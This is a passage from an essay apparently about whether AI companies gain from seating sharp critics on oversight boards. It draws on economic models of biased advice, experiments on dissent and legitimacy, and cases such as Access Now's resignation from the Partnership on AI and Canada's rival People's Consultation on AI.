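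AI companies also have less reason to invite their opponents than the World Bank did. The Bank met with dam campaigners because protests had made its projects expensive, and it could not move a dam away from the people who objected to it. Users and victims of an AI system may live in many different countries and never meet. Google's employees and OpenAI's investors have imposed similar costs on their companies, but most outside critics have not been able to.

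## Do dissenting members make a group decide better?

The cases so far cannot show whether dissent itself improves decisions, because no organisation ran the same board with and without its critics. Economists have studied the question with models of advice, and psychologists with experiments in which they control who disagrees. In the models, a critic is the better adviser when a mistake would be serious, provided the decision-maker might still change their mind. In the experiments, sincere disagreement usually makes small groups think harder and sometimes leads them to better decisions, but studies of working teams are less encouraging.

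### What a biased adviser can reveal

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) argues that a rational decision-maker can learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one, for the same reason that a critic's approval is more informative than a friendly reviewer's. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a proposal.

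Suppose an AI system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, and a company can ask either a friendly adviser or a critic whether to launch it. The friendly adviser approves 95 per cent of safe systems and 60 per cent of unsafe ones. The critic approves 50 per cent of safe systems and 5 per cent of unsafe ones.

Out of 100 such systems, 60 are safe and 40 are unsafe. The friendly adviser clears 57 of the safe ones and 24 of the unsafe ones, so clearance raises the probability that a system is safe from 0.60 to 57/81, or 0.70. The critic clears 30 safe systems and 2 unsafe ones, so clearance raises it to 30/32, or 0.94. An objection changes the probability more when it comes from the friendly adviser, who objects to 3 safe systems and 16 unsafe ones, which lowers it to 3/19, or 0.16. The critic objects to 30 safe systems and 38 unsafe ones, which lowers it only to 30/68, or 0.44.

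Which adviser is more useful depends on how sure the company needs to be before it launches.

| Probability of safety the company requires | More useful adviser |
|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | Neither, because the company launches whatever they say |
| 0.16 to 0.44 | Friendly adviser, because the critic's objection would not stop a launch |
| 0.44 to 0.55 | Friendly adviser, although the company would follow either |
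| 0.55 to 0.70 | Critic, although the company would follow either |
| 0.70 to 0.94 | Critic, because the friendly adviser's clearance is not enough |
| Above 0.94 | Neither, because the company never launches |

The change at 0.55 comes from comparing which systems get launched under each adviser. A company that follows the friendly adviser launches 27 more safe systems than one that follows the critic, but also 22 more unsafe ones, so it should prefer the critic if an unsafe launch costs more than about 1.2 times what a safe launch earns. The friendly adviser may be the sensible choice for a photo filter, but almost anyone would want the critic for an armed drone.

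The result does not always favour critics. An executive who already leans towards launching may do best to consult people who lean the same way, because only an objection from them would change the decision. Psychologists call this selective exposure and usually treat it as a failing, but Calvert showed that it can be rational even when biased advice is no easier to get than other advice.

A critic's usefulness also depends on who decides how probable safety must be before a launch. A company receives the revenue from a launch but often bears only part of the harm, so it may accept a lower probability of safety than the public would. If the public requires 0.8 and the company requires only 0.3, the critic is the right adviser for the public but has no effect on the company, which would launch every dangerous system even if she objected to them all.

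A company could consult both advisers. If they make their mistakes independently, a system they both approve is safe with probability 0.96, and one they both reject is safe with probability 0.09. But in just over half of all cases, the friendly adviser would approve and the critic would object, as expected. The system would then be safe with probability 0.56, close to the probability before the company consulted either of them.

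Adding an adviser can also change how honestly the others speak. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser who knows less, a biased adviser who knows more, or both. As the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may do best to drop the loyal one, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser. So balancing every critic on a board with a supporter is not always best.

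These calculations reduce advice to yes or no, and they assume the company knows how each adviser leans. Real boards also give reasons, and when a critic points out a fault, the company can check it even if it doesn't trust her judgment about the launch.

### Why a critic may work harder but share less

Calvert's advisers differ in what they recommend. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, also consider how much work an adviser does before making a recommendation. In their model, the adviser and the decision-maker want the same outcome but start with different beliefs about the facts. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence and whether to reveal what they find.

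An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker searches harder for evidence, for two reasons. First, he expects the evidence to show that the decision-maker is mistaken, which would help him persuade. Second, if he brings no evidence, the decision-maker may suspect him of hiding evidence that went against him, so he has a reason to find something he can show. Both reasons are weaker for an adviser who already agrees with the decision-maker.

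But an adviser who disagrees more also hides more of what he finds. Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser who agrees with the company finds useful evidence 30 per cent of the time and always shares it. A moderate dissenter finds evidence 60 per cent of the time and shares it in four cases out of five, so the company receives it 48 per cent of the time. An extreme dissenter finds it 80 per cent of the time but shares it in only two cases out of five, so the company receives it 32 per cent of the time. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker with a wide choice of advisers should pick one with some difference of opinion. The benefit does not depend on the dissenter having better ideas. In a summary for a Harvard law forum, they explain that they wanted to know whether disagreement could be valuable without bringing any new insight.

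They also found that handing the decision to the adviser can discourage effort, because someone who can decide alone no longer has to persuade anybody. This gives some support to Rick Smith's view that Axon's sceptics should advise and not govern. But in the model, everyone shares the same goals and evidence can change the decision-maker's mind. Smith's company and its critics may have wanted different things, and a critic who thinks the company will launch regardless has little reason to study test results.

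In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why it can help to have people argue opposite sides. Suppose a company pays one investigator to look for evidence both for and against a launch, and his reward depends on the decision. Strong evidence on both sides may cancel out and lead to the same decision as finding nothing, so once he has evidence for one side, he has little incentive to look for the other. Two advocates with opposite causes avoid this problem because each gains by finding evidence for one side. Each may conceal awkward facts, but the opponent has a motive to uncover them. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, finds that people who already favour a side also cost less to hire than impartial ones.

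This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for seating a sharp critic. A company's product already has advocates, including the team that built it, but an advisory board of neutral experts has nobody whose job is to argue against the product. Courts, however, give both sides access to the evidence. A critic who attends twice a year and sees only what the company chooses to show her is at a disadvantage against a product team with full-time staff and all the data.

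### How many opponents can block a vote?

The models above have one person deciding after hearing advice. When the members decide by voting, opponents can also prevent a decision.

Suppose a board of twelve needs eight votes to approve a system. Each open-minded member votes for it with probability 0.8, independently of the others, while a committed opponent never does. With no committed opponents, the board approves the system 93 per cent of the time. With two, the figure falls to 68 per cent, because at least eight of the remaining ten must vote yes. With four, it falls to 17 per cent, because all eight open-minded members must vote yes.

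A board that doesn't approve might still agree to object, so it is deadlocked only when neither side gets enough votes. The last column below gives the chance of deadlock, assuming an objection also needs eight votes.

| Committed opponents | Approves, eight votes needed | Approves, seven votes needed | No decision, eight votes needed either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 7% |
| Two | 68% | 88% | 32% |
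| Four | 17% | 50% | 78% |

Lowering the requirement from eight votes to seven makes almost as much difference as removing two opponents. With four opponents, this raises the chance of approval from 17 to 50 per cent. Under the eight-vote rule, a fifth opponent would make approval impossible, however good the system was.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that members vote independently. Members who read the same report and listen to one another tend to vote the same way. If the open-minded members always did so, the board would approve 80 per cent of systems whether it had no committed opponents or four. Real boards will fall somewhere between these two results, so four opponents are dangerous mainly when the other members are unsure.

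Opponents on a board don't have to cause deadlock, even under a demanding voting rule. Axon's advisory board voted eight to four against the Taser drone, which would have counted as a decision under either threshold. And a deadlock on an advisory board doesn't necessarily stop the company from acting.

### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

An organisation that wants disagreement without including opponents can ask a loyal member to argue the other side. The Catholic Church did this from 1587, when it gave an official, known as the "devil's advocate", the task of arguing against proposed saints. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that role-playing could replace real disagreement.

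Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how she began testing this in 1998 with three graduate students. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose compensation for the victim's pain and suffering from eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. All initially favoured less than $150,000.

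The researchers had scripted the messages each participant received. Two of the other three people always agreed with her. The third also agreed in some groups, sincerely wanted high compensation in others, and in the rest argued for it because the experimenter had told him to play devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter made the same arguments.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of the position they already held, so an exercise meant to open their minds seems to have helped them practise arguing for their existing view.

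Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then looked at participants' solutions as well as their thoughts. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with one member, a scripted accomplice, disagreeing with the rest. She played either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The others either didn't know the devil's advocate's real opinion, knew it was the opposite of what she argued, or knew it was the same. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions than the others.

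Asking a dissenter to play devil's advocate removed the benefit of her dissent, even though she used the same words as a sincere dissenter and everyone knew that both believed what they were saying. Spirituality & Health suggests that people treat someone playing a role differently because they cannot persuade her to change her mind.

If a chair introduces a critic as the board's official sceptic, colleagues may assume she objects because it is her job, even if she means what she says. A critic with an ordinary seat might be harder to dismiss. Nobody seems to have tested this on a real board, and a critic with a long public record would be more obviously sincere than a student who sent messages through a computer.

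Nemeth's experiments measured how people thought and what ideas they produced, not whether a group made the right decision. Other studies that did measure this have found more favorable results for devil's advocates. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk write that past research found groups did better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal friction, which could make the decision harder to carry out. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, calls the evidence on devil's advocates mixed and says they are likely to help much less than real dissenters.

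These findings are compatible, because an assigned critic may be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. Groups may also do best with both. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep investing in a failing course in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*. Groups of three allocated money between two alternatives over several decisions. Some groups contained members who already disagreed, and some had a devil's advocate. The tendency fell in groups that had both. The people who disagreed may have felt permitted to say so because someone had been formally assigned to dissent.

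Nemeth allows for one substitute for a real dissenter. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes a decision-maker who spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then answers questions about them. She thinks this comes about as close as a procedure can. A company that can't recruit any critics could at least ask its decision-makers to do this.

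### When each member knows something different

Board members often know different things, and dissent might help them combine what they know. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested this with 135 groups of three students. In a hidden profile, the facts that favour the best option are spread among the members, so it looks unattractive to each of them until they share their information.

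The students had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. Candidate C was clearly best on the full information, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet listed only some of these points, showing three good and three bad for C, and four good and two bad for each rival. Most students therefore preferred one of the rivals before the discussion began.

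The researchers then formed groups according to these preferences and required a unanimous choice:

- When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7 per cent) ended up choosing C.
- When they disagreed but nobody preferred C, 12 of 46 groups (26 per cent) chose C.
- When they disagreed and one member preferred C, 26 of 42 groups (62 per cent) chose C.

All 19 groups whose members had seen every fact from the start chose correctly.

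In the middle result, the dissenters were wrong but still helped, because their groups could not settle the matter at once and had to keep talking. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that began in agreement, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 54 per cent. One group that began in agreement compared preferences and chose its favourite without mentioning any facts.

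Three-person groups with one dissenter chose correctly as often as groups in which all three members disagreed with each other. That is encouraging for a board that can recruit only one critic, although one critic would be a smaller share of a twelve-member board than of a group of three.

The evidence that mistaken dissenters help is weaker than the evidence that correct ones do. The difference between 7 and 26 per cent was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and three-quarters of the groups with mistaken dissenters still chose the wrong pilot. Having a student in the group who favoured C, the best candidate, had a larger effect. Those students were not randomly selected, because the researchers had to wait for someone to prefer C, but the result fits common sense, since a critic who has noticed a real danger will usually be more useful than one who has not.

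Earlier experiments did not find the same thing. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recount that Stasser and Titus, who introduced this kind of task in 1985, expected disagreement to help but found that it did not. Groups split between two wrong options chose correctly 12 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for groups whose information all pointed to the same wrong option. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and others, groups with a single dissenter were right only 5 per cent of the time, hardly better than groups in full agreement, which were never right. Groups in which everyone disagreed were right 50 per cent of the time, but they had three members and three options, so one member always favoured the right answer from the start.

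The failure in 1985 may have been due to the method. The researchers controlled what information people received but not what they concluded from it, and at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended preferences. The other explanation, which is more worrying for boards, is that the 1985 groups had two opposing pairs, and people with an ally may hold their position where a lone dissenter would have to explain herself. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues left that possibility for later research. A board split into a company bloc and a campaigners' bloc resembles the 1985 groups more than the groups Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied.

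### Politically opposed editors on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors care about their subjects and may argue for years, unlike laboratory groups, which disagree about pilots they have never met. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) examined about 233,000 English-language Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in 2019, and Joanna Bryson linked to it after Google's council collapsed.

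The researchers inferred each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to articles on American conservatism and on American liberalism. They counted an article's editors as polarised when their politics varied widely, and graded the article's quality with software. After allowing for the article's length, the number of edits and the editors' experience, they found that more polarised teams produced better articles. The relationship was much stronger for articles on politics than for those on social issues or science.

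Shi and colleagues report that a one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles. But they placed editors on a scale from -1 to +1 and measured polarisation as the variance of their positions, so one unit is the difference between a team in perfect agreement and a team split equally between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression used this scale, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12 per cent, a much smaller but still useful effect.

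The discussion pages suggest how opponents managed to work together. Polarised teams argued more, but they were less abusive, kept to fewer topics and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the one requiring a neutral point of view. Administrators could lock a page or ban someone who broke the rules. Editors still disliked having to convince stubborn opponents of things they considered obvious.

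Balance seems to have been important. In a survey of 118 editors, respondents described lone editors trying to correct an article that a like-minded group controlled. These conflicts were more bitter and often ended in a ban. A single campaigner on a company's board may be in a similar position. This seems to conflict with the laboratory finding that one dissenter is enough, but the lone student in the pilot experiment faced only two people, who had no prior loyalty to each other, while the lone editor faced a community that had already settled on its version.

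*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats political division among the Serbian site's editors as a strength. According to the paper, longer arguments lead to articles that present several points of view instead of favouring one party's.

The Wikipedia editors joined their teams voluntarily. People who choose to work with political opponents may be unusually patient, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that randomly formed teams might do worse. They also point out that anyone who wants to influence the Wikipedia article on climate change has to deal with whoever else is editing it. Members of a company's board are less bound to one another, because a frustrated critic can resign and the company can stop calling meetings.

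### Why studies of working teams look worse

*The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) combined 116 studies covering 8,880 groups. It did not find a strong negative link between a group's performance and task conflict, meaning disagreement about the work itself. The link was more favourable in top management teams, in studies that measured the quality of decisions, and where task conflict did not go together with personal hostility. These findings are encouraging for an oversight board, provided its members can argue without coming to dislike each other.

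Yuan, Yin and Sun (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in a newer and larger analysis, *The paradox of team conflict revisited*. They distinguish conflict about tasks, relationships, procedures and status. According to UIC Business' *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, they found that all four undermine performance, including disagreement about the task, which managers often hear is healthy.

This does not refute the experiments, partly because conflict and dissent are different things. Three people can each prefer a different pilot and discuss it in a friendly way. Much of the research on working teams also relies on members' own reports of conflict, and a failing team will probably argue more and remember arguing more. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues similarly objected that studies asking people to rate past dissent cannot show what caused what. Still, an organisation that appoints a sharp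 critic gets disagreement and some risk of hostility, and it would be reckless to plan only for the disagreement.

Whether dissent helps may depend on how it is expressed. MacBride (2015) reported on research by Lindred Greer, who co-wrote the 2012 analysis, into teams where one person or a small minority points out weaknesses in the team's approach. Dissent helped when the dissenter raised it so carefully that colleagues hardly noticed a conflict. Google similarly said it wanted council members who were forceful but would also listen. Many sharp critics have made their names by being hard to ignore, although someone who is fierce in a newspaper may be tactful in a meeting.

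### From an hour in a laboratory to years on a board

The students choosing a pilot received nine euros for an experiment that took about 100 minutes, and entered a draw for a music voucher if their group was right. Their careers didn't depend on the answer, and they would probably never work together again. Board members meet for years, and within a few meetings everyone can predict what the critic will say. This may weaken the effect Nemeth found, since people have less reason to reconsider an objection they have already answered. But more time together can also help, as it did on the dams commission, where opponents learned to trust each other over two years.

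A critic's concern for her reputation changes the advice she gives. A campaigner who clears a product may lose her supporters. Suppose the critic in the earlier example fears this and withholds three in five of the clearances she would otherwise give. Her clearance still raises the probability that a system is safe from 0.60 to 0.94, but she now clears about 13 systems in 100 instead of 32. Her objection becomes nearly uninformative, lowering the probability only from 0.60 to 0.55.

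If the friendly adviser withholds half of his objections to keep a well-paid seat, his clearance raises the probability to 0.65 instead of 0.70. The company and the public may not know he is doing this, and would then trust his approval more than they should. A critic's supporters and a company's money can both corrupt advice, so a board that worries about only one of them will misjudge some of its members.

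The experiments also gave groups a problem that members could solve by pooling what they knew. An oversight body often lacks the facts it needs, as New York's task force did when the city would not list its algorithms. Disagreement makes people share more of what they know, but it cannot reveal documents that a company withholds. Many of the questions that divide boards, such as whether to trust the police with Axon's drone, also have no answer that a researcher could mark as correct.

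None of these experiments included anyone like a sharp critic. The dissenting students preferred a different pilot but accepted that the airline would hire one, whereas a campaigner against facial recognition opposes any use of it. The nearest evidence comes from bodies such as Britain's radiation committee, whose dissenters never accepted the majority's conclusions. It is therefore a guess that the benefits of disagreement extend to someone who rejects every option. They might, since mistaken dissenters helped the students by prolonging the discussion, but a long discussion is less useful if one participant has ruled out agreeing.

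In the laboratory, the people who heard the dissent also made the choice. Members of an advisory board hear the critic and then report to executives who were not there, and the dams commissioners had the same difficulty with governments. Nemeth's results concern people who have to listen to a dissenter, so a company that wants the benefit would need to have its decision-makers hear the critic themselves.

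## Does seating critics win public trust, and why do some critics refuse?

People think better of a decision-making process when they hear that officials consulted both sides, but this does little to make them accept a decision they dislike. No experiment seems to have put a sharp critic on an AI oversight body and measured the public's reaction, so most of the evidence comes from studies of food packaging, sugary drinks, Facebook posts and police misconduct. This evidence also helps explain why some critics refuse a seat. If a critic's name reassures people who don't know what the body can do, joining may help mislead them.

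### Trust in the process

In *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, Beyers and Arras (2021) showed 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 company leaders a newspaper article about an invented European rule requiring organic packaging for all food. The article had five versions, which differed only in whom the regulator had consulted. Readers rated the decision and the procedure behind it separately. The table shows how acceptable they found the procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

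| Whom the regulator consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Anyone who wished to respond | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Citizens thought a committee of business groups was no better than no consultation at all. They preferred a mixed committee even to a consultation open to everybody. Company leaders also rated the mixed committee highest, though its lead over the business-only committee was not quite statistically significant. Only 4.4 per cent of invited companies took part.

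Acceptance of the packaging rule itself did not differ significantly between the five versions. Right-wing citizens, who tended to like the rule less, accepted it much more readily if they approved of the procedure. But people who already like a rule may judge the procedure more favorably, and Beyers and Arras warn against treating this link as causal.

*(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making* (Rasmussen and Reher, 2022) reports a larger experiment with 9,357 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. Participants read about two parliamentary decisions, one on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and one on limiting sugar in drinks. The researchers randomly varied whether parliament had heard from equal numbers of business groups and environmental or consumer groups, mostly from one side, or from neither. They also varied which side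 got the result it wanted. Participants rated the process from 1 to 5.

Compared with inviting equal numbers from each side, inviting mostly business groups lowered the rating by 0.49 points, and inviting mostly environmental or consumer groups lowered it by 0.33. Inviting neither lowered it by 0.95. A panel that leans towards critics therefore loses some trust, but less than one that leans towards industry. Participants generally thought business groups had more money and were less representative of society. Those who saw no such difference were almost as unhappy when environmental or consumer groups dominated as when business groups did.

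Giving the under-represented side the decision it wanted did not make up for its lack of seats. If the same is true of AI, a company with an industry-heavy board cannot fully make up for the imbalance by adopting the safeguards its critics asked for. In a follow-up paper, *Public opinion towards Interest groups*, Rasmussen and Reher (2024) found that people with ties to campaigning groups were more sensitive to whether those groups were represented.

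### Liking the outcome

Rasmussen and Reher also asked participants beforehand what they thought of each policy. Participants who strongly supported the decision rated the process about 0.65 points higher than those who strongly opposed it. Agreement with the outcome thus mattered somewhat more than whether the hearing was balanced or dominated by business, but less than whether parliament had consulted either side.

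*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) found that whether people agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy far more than who supposedly made it. In the experiment, 93 US Facebook users saw decisions to remove or keep contested posts, each attributed at random to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. On a legitimacy scale with a 20-point range, the expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. Whether participants agreed with the decision could change the score by about 7.4 points.

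The results of the two experiments probably differ partly because of their questions. Rasmussen and Reher asked only about the process, while one of Pan and colleagues' five questions was whether participants were satisfied with how the panel had handled the decision. Someone who wanted the post removed would naturally say no if it stayed up. But the other four questions gave similar results, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

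Pan and colleagues told participants very little about who the experts were or how Facebook would choose them. Participants trusted the experts mainly for their training. Only 8 per cent of those who thought the expert panel was the most impartial option mentioned its independence from Facebook. A critic's independence may therefore impress the public less than her supporters expect, unless she also has recognised expertise.

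In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) told 3,000 Americans to suppose that they disagreed with a panel's decision, to account for the influence of outcomes. Participants gave panels of experts in the relevant field an average legitimacy rating of 4.2 out of 7. The head of the social media company scored about 1.4 points lower, almost exactly the same as a coin flip. Panels of ordinary people initially scored below the experts, but their ratings rose when they were politically balanced, larger, tested for knowledge of the news and allowed to discuss the case, and the best of them matched the experts.

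So a panel's membership can matter even to people who dislike its decision, although participants only imagined disagreeing. The finding is also relevant to a proposal to choose ethics boards by lot so that industry has less influence over them, which is summarised in The Living Library's *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*. A large and well-informed board chosen this way might win as much trust as a panel of experts. But a lottery would include sharp critics only in proportion to their share of the population, so the board could have none.

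### When overseers disagree in public

A board with critics on it will sometimes contradict the organisation it oversees. In *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation with 2,503 US adults, who read about an officer accused of misconduct. In some versions, only the police chief judged the case. In others, a civilian review board also investigated and either agreed or disagreed with the chief.

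On average, adding the board did not make participants more likely to think the investigation was fair, though it did reassure those who strongly disliked the police. Trust in the chief did not rise significantly when the board agreed with him. When the board disagreed, trust in him fell by about a third of a standard deviation, and trust in the board fell too. Political views made a large difference to trust in the board. When it found misconduct that the chief had denied, liberals trusted it more and conservatives trusted it less.

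Schiff and colleagues measured how much participants trusted the chief and the board, not whether that trust was deserved. If a police chief has wrongly cleared an officer, people ought to trust him less. An executive who wants the company to look trustworthy could still take this result as a reason to keep critics out, or at least to keep their disagreements private, but a public that wants to know whom to trust may prefer a different board.

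### What surveys about AI add

Research on AI oversight mostly compares types of institution, not types of member. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulations. Respondents preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology companies, but only by about 3 percentage points, while they preferred safety to innovation by 12 points. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. Even the less popular options scored above the middle of the rating scale, so many people might accept a company's own oversight arrangements if they looked respectable.

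In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. These respondents may like having several parties watch one another, but the question was about running AI systems and did not mention critics.

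The closest study to the question of whether seating critics wins public trust is an experiment in *Which Agency to Regulate AI?* by Rozas and Pérez-Durán. They had 1,200 people in Spain rate designs for a European AI agency that differed in the role of stakeholder groups and in whether the agency's decisions were binding. The abstract describes the experiment but doesn't give its results.

### How a critic's name can mislead

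The readers in Beyers and Arras's experiment learned who sat on the committee but not whether the regulator had taken its advice. The mixed membership alone improved their opinion of the procedure. Beyers and Arras acknowledge the "possible disturbing implication" that officials and journalists could manipulate people by how they describe a consultation.

Suppose that half of all AI companies would act on a critic's advice and half would ignore it. At first, 80 per cent of the receptive companies appoint critics and only 20 per cent of the others do. A company with a critic on its board then has an 80 per cent chance of being receptive, compared with 50 per cent for all companies. The unreceptive companies notice that critics reassure people, and soon 80 per cent of them have appointed critics too. A critic's presence now provides no information about whether a company is receptive, so the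 probability is back to 50 per cent, but anyone who has not noticed the change still believes it is 80.

Refusals can partly fix this. If half of the critics whom unreceptive companies approach decline and nobody replaces them, only 40 per cent of those companies will have a critic, and a critic's presence will raise the probability that a company is receptive to 67 per cent. So even a critic who is willing to compromise could have a good reason to refuse, but she has to guess correctly which companies are receptive. The advocates who declined to join Axon's board had reasonable doubts about it, yet the board went on to change several products.

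Companies that engage in ethics washing have a further motive to recruit critics, since respected members may reassure legislators who are considering regulation. It is easier to show that companies hope for this than that it works, and nobody seems to have shown that a legislature dropped a bill because a company had appointed critics. But users may trust a company less if they think it is only pretending to follow ethical guidelines, according to *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of research. Google's council drew a staff petition within a week and probably reduced trust in the company overall.

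### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

In *TVA and the Grass Roots*, Philip Selznick used the idea of co-optation to explain what else an organisation might want from outsiders. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the US government created in 1933 to build dams, supply electricity and help farmers in a poor region. The TVA promised to work through local institutions, and Selznick examined what it gave up by doing so.

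Selznick distinguished between formal and informal co-optation. An organisation uses the formal kind when it needs public consent or help with administration. It gives outsiders visible positions, so they share responsibility for its decisions, but it keeps control. Selznick thought the TVA's local farmers' associations were largely co-opted this way. When outsiders are strong enough to threaten the organisation, it uses informal co-optation, giving them real influence, often without announcing it. The TVA left much of its farm programme to state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an organisation that mainly served better-off farmers. The TVA then sided with the colleges and the Farm Bureau against other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers.

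Co-optation can change the organisation as much as it changes the outsiders. A critic who can offer only her reputation will probably get a formal seat, while people the company depends on may win real concessions without one, as Google's employees did.

### What insiders can get

Critics who accept seats can reply that outsiders often don't know what to object to. Axon's board heard about the Taser drone a year before the public did. Evelyn Douek is sceptical of Meta's Oversight Board, but in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* she credits it with achieving meaningful reforms and shedding light on "otherwise completely opaque processes" inside the company.

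Winning a real concession on one product shows that a board seat can have value, but it doesn't answer the charge of ethics washing, because the same board can still make a more harmful product look respectable. A critic deciding whether to join has to compare what she might change with the credit the company will get from her name, and she can't measure either in advance.

### A rival board for Facebook

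In September 2020 a group of Facebook's critics launched their own body, the Real Facebook Oversight Board. Accountable Tech had complained in July that the company's official board would not start work until late autumn, too late to be of much use in that year's US presidential election. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr helped to organise the critics' board, and its members included Maria Ressa and Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar who had attacked the business of collecting personal data. They had no access to Facebook's internal documents and no power over its decisions, but they could criticise its advertising and business model immediately, without waiting for a user to appeal.

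Among other things, the rival board wanted Facebook to ban advertisements about the election result until it was settled. On 7 October the company said it would suspend political advertising in the United States after the polls closed. The rival board may have contributed to this, but many others were also pressing Facebook about the election, and the company may already have been planning the suspension. The rival board did give journalists an organised group of critics to quote. Whether it changed the public's opinion of the official board is unknown.

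### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Access Now, an international digital rights group, first tried working from inside. In 2019 it joined the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by large technology companies. Access Now wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and needed binding safeguards as well. One of its staff also sat on the European expert group that dropped its red lines that year, so Access Now knew that demands for prohibitions could be dropped.

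Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020. Its letter described "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and recognised that the Partnership's publications would never match that position.

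By then the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit or campaigning groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). Its members included the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International, which had supported bans on facial recognition, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which sold it. The Partnership took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Its executive director, Terah Lyons, said changing an industry took time and some companies had already made incremental changes, but she declined to name companies involved in its work on fairness and transparency.

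Having many nonprofit members had not made the Partnership widely trusted. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey in which the US public rated its trust in various organisations from 0 to 3. The Partnership averaged 1.35, compared with 1.20 for Google and 0.78 for Facebook, though the questions were not identical and many respondents had probably never heard of the Partnership.

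Access Now put its complaint on record by leaving, obtained a public reply from Lyons and freed its staff to campaign for bans. There is no sign that the Partnership changed its position on facial recognition as a result. Amazon and Microsoft had paused sales of the technology to US police four months earlier, during mass protests, so the resignation did not cause those pauses. Since Lyons would not give names, outsiders cannot tell whether she or Access Now was right about the companies.

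### Canada's rival consultation

In October 2025 Canada's government held a 30-day public consultation on a national AI strategy and appointed a task force to advise it. The consultation received more than 11,300 submissions, and the task force's 28 members submitted 32 reports, according to Digital Journal.

Civil society groups rejected the process as a rushed "national sprint". Their open letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026 and make the task force more representative. OpenMedia, a digital rights group that signed the letter, objected in *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the government had asked almost nothing about AI's harms. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026) called the task force "heavily skewed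 towards industry".

The groups then held their own People's Consultation on AI from 21 January to 23 March 2026, giving people about twice as long to respond as the official consultation had. They sent all the submissions to parliamentary committees and federal offices (People's Consultation on AI, 2026). They had submitted their open letter to the official consultation, so they did not boycott it completely.

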